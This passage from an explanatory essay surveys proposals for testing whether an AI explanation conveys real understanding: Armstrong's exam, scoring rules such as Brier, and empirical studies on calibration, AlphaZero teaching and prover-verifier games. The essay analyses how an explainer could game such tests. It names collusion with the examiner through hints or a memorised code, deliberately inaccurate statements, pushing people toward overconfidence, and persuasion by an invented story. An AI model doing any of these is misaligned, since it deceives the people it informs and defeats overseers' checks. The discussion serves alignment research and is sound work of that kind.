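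The examiner doesn't know P′, so it can't give the answer away. It also can't see or hear the person. In a long conversation, however, it could find out what the explainer said, work out the answer and pass it on.

If the answer to 99% of the questions were "no", the explainer could tell the person to say "no" every time. Armstrong prevents this by including the negation of every question, so that exactly half the answers are "yes". But the examiner could still give hints. If P made one answer 95% likely, the examiner could word the question to suggest that answer, and the person would usually be right without having learned anything. The designers therefore choose questions that are close to 50-50 given P.

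Running an exam after every conversation would be tedious, so the exam happens only with a small probability ε. The explainer can't tell when an exam will come, so it has to prepare the person every time.

### A small exam about the weather

Suppose P treats heat, rain and wind as three independent coin tosses. The exam has six questions: whether the day is hot, rainy or windy, and whether it is *not* hot, *not* rainy or *not* windy. The explainer then learns that the day is hot, rainy and windy.

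A person who hears only "hot and rainy" will get four questions right and have to guess the other two, for an average score of 5/6, or 83%. The table shows the average scores for six answers, assuming the person believes the answer, draws every conclusion that follows from it and guesses the rest. The last two columns show the scores if the designers choose different questions.

| What the explainer says | Questions about heat, rain and wind | Questions in Miller's words | All 70 balanced questions |
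|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hot, rainy | 83% | 83% | 71% |
| Hot | 67% | 67% | 63% |
| Hot, rainy, still | 67% | 67% | 43% |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 67% | 0% | 43% |
| Cold, dry, still | 0% | 67% | 43% |

With the six ordinary questions, the exam ranks answers in the same order as Tichý's average measure of truthlikeness. If the questions are instead about whether the day is hot, minnesotan or arizonan, the last two answers swap ranks.

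The last column uses every question that is exactly balanced given P. There are 70 of these, one for each way to choose the four of the eight kinds of day on which the answer is "yes". Any false but complete forecast gives the same answer as the truth to 30 of the 70, so it scores 43%, however close it is to the truth. Someone who heard nothing and guessed would score 50%.

So the exam doesn't by itself determine how much simplification is acceptable, because that depends on the questions. They take over the role that a margin, a subject matter or a list of difference-makers plays in other accounts:

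- The school formula for a pendulum passes if the questions are about narrow swings and times to the nearest tenth of a second.
- The Tube map passes if they are about the order of the stations and fails if they are about walking times.
- "Gas molecules don't attract each other" passes if they are about pressure near one atmosphere and fails if they are about the cold nozzle of a fire extinguisher.

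A false answer can also pass. A pupil who believes that electrons run on orbits would do well in an exam on the colours of hydrogen lamps. Someone who starts with mistaken beliefs can even score better after hearing a falsehood than after hearing the truth. A person who thinks there are either 7 or 100 planets would do better on most questions after hearing the false statement "fewer than eight" than after the true one, "more than seven". Armstrong asks whether an AI should give people inaccurate information that leaves them with a more accurate impression, and his exam would reward an AI for doing so.

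### Which facts matter

One commenter objected that the plan depends on choosing good questions. If the questions cover everything the explainer has learned, most will be about changes no human cares about, and a person could do well without noticing the change that matters. Armstrong agreed that this was a problem. One suggestion was to have a third AI set questions that the explainer could answer but the person would probably get wrong, although these might be too hard for anyone to prepare for.

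A few months later, Armstrong (2017) proposed in *Understanding the important facts* that a person understands the important facts about a possible future if no short statement that made their picture of it more accurate would radically change how good they think it is. His example of a statement that would change their view is that everyone in that future is under the influence of brain slugs. By this test, the parent who hopes for weight loss hasn't understood the dulaglutide trial, because one sentence about body mass index could change their view of the drug.

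True statements can also cause needless alarm. In Armstrong's example, the brain slugs turn out to be a popular kind of hat that stores backup memories. He therefore suggested that such a statement could be left out if further statements that increase accuracy would undo its effect. This rule works for the hats but seems too lenient, because a salesman who has left out a side effect can often find another true statement that would restore the customer's enthusiasm.

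### Passing without understanding

Another commenter on *True understanding comes from passing exams* described a way to pass the exam without understanding anything. The explainer compresses what it knows into a short code and has the person memorize the code as a memory palace, a set of objects placed in imagined rooms. The examiner knows how the code works, though not what the objects are, so it can turn a question about protein ratios into "Is the third object in the memory palace a warm colour?"

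In the weather exam, the explainer could have the person memorize three red objects, standing for hot, rainy and windy. "Is the day minnesotan?" then becomes "Are the first two objects the same colour?" The person could answer all 70 questions correctly without knowing that they were about the weather. Asking many questions doesn't prevent this if a few facts determine all the answers.

Armstrong accepted that the trick could work if the person was willing to use it and did better with it than with real understanding. But he thought it was brittle, because both AIs have to know the exact sequence of objects, and the designers might be able to break it by making the AIs less certain about each other. He was also unsure whether memorized data would beat something like understanding for a billion or more questions. When someone suggested that the explainer could compress a table of answers,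 he replied that the table "has to run on a human mind", and that understanding helps people run things like that.

His reply is plausible for rich subjects, where a person can't memorize enough objects or combine them quickly. It is weaker for a narrow subject with few facts to convey.

It is also unclear whether suitable questions exist. They must be easy to generate automatically and incomprehensible in their original form, but possible to restate in words a person can understand. One commenter could think only of questions that met the first two conditions but not the third, such as whether one of thousands of numbers describing a physical system will exceed a certain value at a certain time.

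### Scoring how sure the asker is

Armstrong's exam records only a yes or a no, so a person who is 51% sure of the right answer scores the same as one who is 99% sure. A related proposal would reward an AI for making a person's beliefs more accurate while leaving their values almost unchanged. That reward could reflect the person's confidence, but it requires a way to score degrees of belief.

The best-known method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between a person's degree of belief and the truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of wind gets a penalty of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the day is windy and 0.6² = 0.36 if it is calm.

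If the real chance of wind is c and the forecaster states p, the expected penalty is

c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = (p − c)² + c(1 − c)

The expected penalty is lowest when p = c, that is, when the forecaster states the real chance. Philosophers call a score with this property *proper*. If c is 60%, the expected penalty is 0.24 for saying "60%" and 0.40 for predicting wind without qualification. The average measure of truthlikeness gave forecasters an incentive to be overconfident, because it ranked the unqualified prediction above leaving out the wind, and the Brier score removes that incentive.

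The Brier score does not measure how close the wrong answers are to the right one. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, gives the example of two guesses about the age of Bob, who is 30.

| Age | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Second guess | 20% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 20% |

The first guess is better because it puts more of the remaining belief on ages next to 30. But the Brier scores for the five ages add up to 0.46 for both guesses.

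### Oddie's argument

Oddie shows in *What Accuracy Could Not Be* that scoring more claims doesn't solve the problem if every claim counts equally, because a person who is nearly right can be wrong about as many claims as a person who is further from the truth. Suppose the day is hot and rainy, and the only features are heat and rain. Leaving aside contradictions, there are 15 different claims to make about them, including ones like "hot or dry". A person who is certain that it is hot and dry is wrong about eight of them, and so is a person who is certain that it is cold and dry. Popper's definition failed because of the same problem.

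Hilary Greaves and David Wallace had suggested giving some claims more weight. If only "hot" and "rainy" count, and count equally, someone certain of "hot and dry" scores 0.5 and someone certain of "cold and dry" scores 1, which is the right order.

Oddie then asks about a third person, who is evenly divided between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy". Each possibility is one error from the truth. He thinks that someone who is certain of "hot and dry" should therefore score no worse than this person, which follows from a principle he calls Proximity. But on the weighted Brier score the divided person gets a penalty of 0.25, half that of the person who is certain.

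This is because someone certain of "hot and dry" gets no penalty on heat and the full penalty of 1 on rain, while someone 50% sure of each gets a penalty of only a quarter on each. Oddie proves that, under some fairly natural conditions, any proper score gives less than half the full penalty for being 50% sure. The person who is 50% sure of each therefore always does better on these two claims. Giving the claims no weight would prevent this, but then the score would no longer reward closeness in the way Oddie wants. He concludes that no score meeting his conditions can be proper and also satisfy Proximity.

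Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, replies that Proximity is too strong a requirement. She and Dunn both hold that a person can value closeness to the truth and also care about how evenly someone spreads belief over the wrong answers. This seems right for someone who has to act on their beliefs. The person who is certain of "hot and dry" will leave the umbrella at home, while the person whose belief is divided may well take it. Schoenfield shows that a weighted Brier score can be proper and still reward closeness when everything else is equal.

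The same approach works for Bob's age. We can score the claims that he is at least 29, at least 30, at least 31 and at least 32, instead of scoring each age separately. The first guess then gets a total penalty of 0.20 and the second gets 0.26. As with Armstrong's exam, the result depends on which questions we choose.

Mărginean defends a combined score differently, by making two changes. He scores only possibilities that exclude one another, so "hot" no longer counts as a separate claim. He also sets the weights after the truth is known, so that belief in a distant possibility can lower the score more than belief in a near one. With the weights he suggests for Oddie's example, near misses have no weight of their own, and the certain person and the divided person tie.

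He also doubts that closeness always works as Proximity assumes. If there are 90 legs in a house that contains only able-bodied people, a guess of 92 is arguably better than 91, although it is further off. This is a good reason not to rely on one measure of distance for every question.

Mărginean's weights make the score no longer proper, a danger Oddie had pointed out for weights that depend on the truth. Suppose someone is 50% sure that the day is hot and rainy, 25% sure that it is hot and dry, and 25% sure that it is cold and rainy. If half the weight goes to the true possibility and half to the one that is wrong about both features, stating these beliefs honestly has an expected penalty of about 0.219, but claiming 67%, 17% and 17% reduces it to 0.208. An AI that aimed to optimize this score would have a reason to make people more confident than its evidence justified. The problem disappears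 if the AI is certain of the full answer, because then it does best by making the person certain too.

### A reward for accurate beliefs

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a language model in a way that resembles both the exam and the belief-accuracy proposal. The model writes a passage, for example about a patient's illness, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader assigned to the right answer, which is also a proper score.

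After this training, the model used phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance" more reliably. Its readers made better-calibrated forecasts than readers of models trained only to be factual, and its passages were about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions outside the training. But the reward depends only on the probability the reader gives the right answer, so the model would get no more reward if a doctor had also considered a closely related illness than if the doctor had considered something absurd.

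An AI whose reward depends on what people believe may also learn to manipulate them. Suppose a parent wrongly thinks that dulaglutide doesn't lower blood sugar. The AI could describe the trial, or it could invent a moving story about a neighbour's child. If the story is more persuasive, telling it will earn the AI a higher score for accurate beliefs. The parent will then hold a true belief for a bad reason, and may be just as easy to persuade of something false.

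Requiring that the parent's values stay the same would rule out some manipulation, but not the invented story, which changes only beliefs. The AI would also have to tell beliefs from values, which is difficult in a sentence like "this drug is worth the side effects". Armstrong's exam also leaves room for manipulation. One commenter noted that it seemed to assume some other safeguard against an AI that altered a person's mind in a terrible way. Separating the two AIs stops them from passing answers to each other, but does not limit how the explainer persuades the person.

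### People who learned from stronger systems

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, taught itself chess and plays far better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether some of the world's best players could learn from it in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They looked for patterns in its internal calculations that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept only the patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of them, and then removed those that human games captured just as well.

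Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve chess puzzles based on these patterns. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same patterns.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 patterns, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

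In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero's line was to attack with the bishop first, provoke a pawn move and then retreat to the same square, because the pawn's new position would later make a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles based on this pattern before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

The grandmasters received no explanation in words, and the researchers doubted that their own descriptions fully captured the patterns, so there was no simplified statement to check for truth. The grandmasters partly overcame this ontology mismatch by studying examples, and testing them on new cases was the natural way to find out whether the teaching had worked.

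However, the experiment had no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues accept that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The scoring may also have missed some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the later puzzles but chose another, which counted as a failure.

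Other researchers have tested whether people can check an AI's work. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

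The researchers then trained the model together with a much smaller one that checked its solutions. Sometimes the larger model had to write correct solutions that the checker would accept, and sometimes convincing wrong ones. Over several rounds, the checker became harder to fool. When writing correct solutions, the larger model then solved many more problems than it had before this training, and people could judge its work about as well as before.

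*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that a model trained to make its solutions easy to check solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee avoided this loss, known as the legibility tax, by dividing the work between a solver, trained only to be right, and a translator, trained to put the solver's solution into a form that is easy to check. The solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. They didn't test the solutions on people, so it is unclear how much easier they were to follow.

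Their arrangement resembles that of a speaker who works out the full answer and then simplifies it. But checking a solution is a different task from Armstrong's exam, since a person can confirm every line and still be unable to solve the next problem.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Warren and colleagues that was more like the exam. People learned from examples to predict blood alcohol levels, then predicted them for new cases. Explanations helped a little. People who had seen counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for those who had seen causal explanations and 59.0% for the control group.

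*Beyond Proxy Metrics* also tested whether AI models could take such exams in place of people. Eight of 14 models ranked the three teaching methods in the same order as the human results, compared with the one in six expected by chance. Using models would make exams much cheaper to run, but an explainer trained on them might learn to teach models better than it teaches people.

Explanations don't always help, at least at first. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people who worked with an AI agent on a fast-paced task did slightly better without explanations, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Those who heard spoken explanations improved fastest but reached about the same peak performance as the others. The result of testing what someone can work out from an answer may therefore depend on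 when they take the test.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a more demanding test for AI systems that make discoveries, which is whether scientists taught by the AI can then solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that were beyond them before. The questions would come from the scientists' own research, which makes it harder to teach to the test. But the results could take years, and they would have to be compared with those of similar scientists who had learned without the AI.
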